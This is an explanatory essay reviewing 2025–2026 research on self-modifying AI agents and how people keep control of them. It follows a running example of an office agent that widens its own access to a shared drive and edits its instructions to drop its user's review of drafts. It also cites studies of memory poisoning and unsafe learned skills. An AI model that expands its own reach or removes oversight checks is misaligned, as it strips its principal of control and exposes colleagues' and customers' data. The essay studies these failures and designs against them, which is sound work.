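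In one test of agents that write their own tools, eight models were given 25 pairs of tasks. On average, the agents handled 65.5 per cent of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool they had written earlier was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. This figure does not compare the agents' behaviour before and after they began writing tools, so some of the danger may come from careless programming in general. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to find a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, in customer data. It later used the tool on medical records, where it missed ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

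In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of agents' saved procedures, or "skills", by erasing everything else between tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into later, harmless tasks. The results show that this can happen, but not how often it would in an office, because half of the tasks the agents learned from were deliberately harmful. The study also used only one language model, MiniMax-M2.7, for all four agents. Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so a customer who compared only usefulness would miss the problem.

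Most of the models tested are no longer the strongest available, and better models may reduce these effects. But greater capability does not reliably protect against them. When Shao and colleagues gave agents memories in which bad behaviour had earned good ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily misled of the seven models, despite being one of the most capable, and GPT-5 was the least easily misled.

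Refusing harmful requests is different from staying within a user's permission. Priya's agent might refuse every harmful request in these tests and still read the shared drive. A test of permission would use ordinary requests and check which files the agent opened and whether it asked first. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) comes a little closer to following a particular change over time. It describes a test of ten set-ups, before learning and after each of five chances to update, to see whether learned rules survive later updates and adapt when they become outdated. One set-up uses a rule only after several episodes have supported it, which might stop an agent from building a policy on a single refund.

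### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the largest body of data on how real users behave with agents. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and individual actions by agents that other organisations built on Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval.

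| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but more interruptions may not mean more supervision overall, because someone who approves every action can refuse one instead of interrupting. Some interruptions also have little to do with supervision. Users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, but in 17 per cent they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

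The experienced users may also have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

Among agents built by other organisations, a person was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks grow longer.

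None of this measures human agency directly. An interruption shows that a user acted, but not that they understood the situation or got what they wanted. A user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied or may be away. The published figures also do not separate changes to an agent's own memory, tools or instructions from its other actions, so the change on day 16 would not appear in them. They also leave out people such as Priya's customer, who had no way to interrupt the agent. Anthropic notes that programmers can test what an agent produces, which is harder to do with a letter.

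Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company sells these agents, but its point is sound because constant approvals would overwhelm reviewers, as they would with drones. The argument is weaker for changes that agents make to themselves. Priya's agent sent hundreds of replies in a month but changed itself only five times, so asking her about the changes would have taken little of her time and protected more of her authority.

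### Separating reach from autonomy

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes a system's autonomy, or how little human involvement it needs, from its agency, or what it can access and do. "Reach" is a clearer name for the second property because it avoids confusion with human agency, which can shrink while a system's reach grows.

| Level | Autonomy: what the person does | Reach: what the system can do |
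|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commands each small task | Work only with the text it receives |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the agent's plan | Read outside sources |
| 4 | Approves important actions | Make changes that are easy to undo |
| 5 | Watches and can intervene | Make changes that are costly to undo |

Safin and Balta argue that designers should give a system less reach the more it works alone, because people have less chance to catch its mistakes. An agent that summarises new laws can run almost unsupervised if it cannot alter official records. They also stress that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action, not on who approves it. Requiring Priya's approval would have given her a chance to stop the letter about the illness, but it would not have made the letter easier to take back.

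The scale reflects only some of the changes in Priya's office. Her agent began at level 4 for autonomy and level 5 for reach, because it sent emails after she approved them. On day 23 it moved to level 5 for autonomy on routine replies. The change on day 16 did not affect its level for reach, because the levels are cumulative and level 5 already includes reading outside sources. The scale is useful for choosing a design, but someone who wants to notice growth in reach needs an itemised list of what the agent can open, alter and contact.

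Safin and Balta also distinguish checkpoints, where the agent always pauses at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent pauses when it judges that it should. Priya's agent turned a checkpoint into an escalation when it added the word "unusual". Escalation saves time, but it is less dependable in an agent that changes itself, because a change can alter the agent's judgement about when to pause.

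### Keeping human review outside the workflow

An agent that can edit its own workflow can also edit a review step inside it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes making human review a separate component that many agents share. Designers give this component rules for when to involve a person, who that person is, what they can do and where they receive the request.

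In Priya's office, the component could require review whenever the agent gains a source of information or drops a check. Under the "who" rule, Priya can decide how the agent handles her replies, but a request to open the shared drive should go to whoever manages it, because it contains her colleagues' notes. That person could approve the request, refuse it or limit it to delivery records. Urgent requests could arrive as messages and the rest as a weekly list.

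The proposal has a gap because it relies on the agent to recognise when a rule applies and then call the review component. After a change to its instructions, the agent might no longer recognise this and so would not call the component. For self-change, it would be safer to put the trigger in the memory store, the tool library and the system that controls accounts, because these handle every change, whether or not the agent reports it.

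Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate the decision. Priya's agent followed this reasoning on day 23, after she had approved 60 drafts without a correction. By the same calculation as for the drone's failure-free hours, she might still object to as many as about 5 per cent of drafts, or two a day if the agent sends 40. This assumes she read the drafts she approved. If she clicked "approve" without reading, we can learn nothing about the drafts from her approvals. Repeated approval is therefore a good reason for the system to ask Priya whether she wants to stop checking, but not to decide for her.

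### Permission that lapses when reach grows

The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes assistants that act under a standing mandate, which the person they serve can revoke. Ferreira distinguishes this mandate from ownership. A software company may run an agent and be able to shut it down, while a customer decides what the agent may do on their behalf. An agent can drift outside its mandate even while performing every task correctly.

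A person can revoke a mandate only if they realise that they should. One remedy is for permission to lapse automatically. Let R₀ be everything the agent could read, alter or contact when a person last approved it, and C₀ the human checks in place at that time. Let Rₜ and Cₜ be the same lists now. The permission remains valid while

Rₜ ⊆ R₀ and C₀ ⊆ Cₜ,

which means that the agent has gained no reach and dropped no check. On day 16, the shared drive would appear in Rₜ but not in R₀. Only the new part needs to lapse, so the tool could go on searching Priya's email while the drive stayed closed. On day 23, the missing check would break the second condition, and Priya would continue to see every draft until she decided otherwise.

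The rule would miss some cases. Suppose the drive's manager had approved full access on day 16. The agent could then read the accounts department's note and use it in a message to the customer without adding anything to either list. The permission would need to link each source to a use, such as "delivery records, to answer questions about delivery". This would be manageable for ten sources but tedious for hundreds.

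Control can also shift without any change to the software. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of credit-scoring programs that began as advice and gained real power over decisions as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. It recommends tracking authority, autonomy and accountability against thresholds, such as the point where people can no longer check every output. A company could watch for growing deference by recording how long Priya spends on each draft. If the time falls to two seconds, her check still appears in Cₜ but probably no longer catches errors.

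The practical objection is that people who keep receiving access requests will grant broad access on the first day to stop them. A narrow starting permission that covers sensible groups of data, such as all delivery records, would reduce the number of requests. If someone granted too much access, the system could withdraw whatever the agent had not used for a month.

### Undoing a change and what grew from it

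Part of rollback is easy in software because every version of an agent's memory, tools and instructions can easily be saved, and physical damage doesn't make old versions unusable. Mao and colleagues tested a skill library of this kind on one of their four agents. The library records each skill's origin, revisions, checks and results. When the agent writes a skill, a checking program examines it and can delete or narrow unsafe parts, but cannot add anything. When the agent later looks for a skill, the library weighs usefulness against risk. It also retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm.

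These checks cut harm in later tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but some repairs removed steps the agent still needed. A second version therefore tested each repair on harmless tasks first and, if the repair failed, put the original skill into a reversible quarantine. It reduced harm by 16.0 percentage points and kept usefulness in later tasks within 1.3 points of an agent without the checks.

Restoring an old version does not necessarily remove everything that came from a bad change. If Priya closes the shared drive on day 31, the agent may still have memories based on the drive's files. Going back to the day 15 version would remove those memories but also discard any useful changes made since. If she had a record of what each memory was based on, she could delete only those that depend on the drive. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well such repairs work, or on whether the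 problem returns once the agent resumes learning. They note that blocking one harmful action does not show that its cause is gone.

Version records also help to trace a change to a person. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) argue that when people and adaptive agents keep responding to each other, their contributions can become impossible to separate. The paper mainly concerns who owns creative work and who is liable for harm. In Priya's case, a good record would show that the agent added the word "unusual" after she had approved 60 drafts, but not who should answer for the edit. Responsibility would be clearer if a named person had to approve any change that removes a check.

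### Which requirements carry over from robots

Using separate software to enforce limits also works well for office agents, and is often simpler than for drones. The company's account system can block access to a folder without predicting the wind or the distance to a boundary. Comparing the agent with the last version a person approved also works, as does recording a person's refusal so that the agent does not keep proposing the same change.

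Testing old and new versions of an agent is much easier than testing a colonoscopist. A tester would need about 700 requests for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 17 to 23 per cent in the share of harmful tasks carried out. A colonoscopist would need years to do that many examinations. Copies of an agent could work through the requests overnight in a closed test environment, although the tests would still cover only the situations that somebody included.

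Approval before release works poorly for an agent that learns daily, because the agent soon differs from the version that was approved. But how often it changes is partly a design choice. A drone with a broken wing has to adapt within seconds, whereas Priya's agent could save its proposed changes until Friday, test them together and apply the ones she accepts. Delaying a better way to phrase delivery dates does almost no harm. If a delay would do harm, such as when a tool starts sending wrong prices, the agent could stop using the tool and wait until Friday to replace it.

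Numerical limits on each change are harder to apply to written instructions. A drone can shift its camera time by no more than 5 percentage points, but a change to a sentence has no equivalent measure. The edit on day 23 added only the word "unusual", yet it removed Priya from most of her correspondence. Because the word has no fixed meaning, the agent could show her fewer drafts next month without changing the instruction.

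Instructions in ordinary language give people without technical training more influence. Priya could never have edited a flight controller, but she can read her agent's instructions, cross out "unusual" and add, "Never mention a customer's health unless the customer has mentioned it to me." This is a real gain in agency, although a written instruction makes the behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate for harmful requests recovered from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Priya should therefore write the instruction and also have someone lock the accounts folder.
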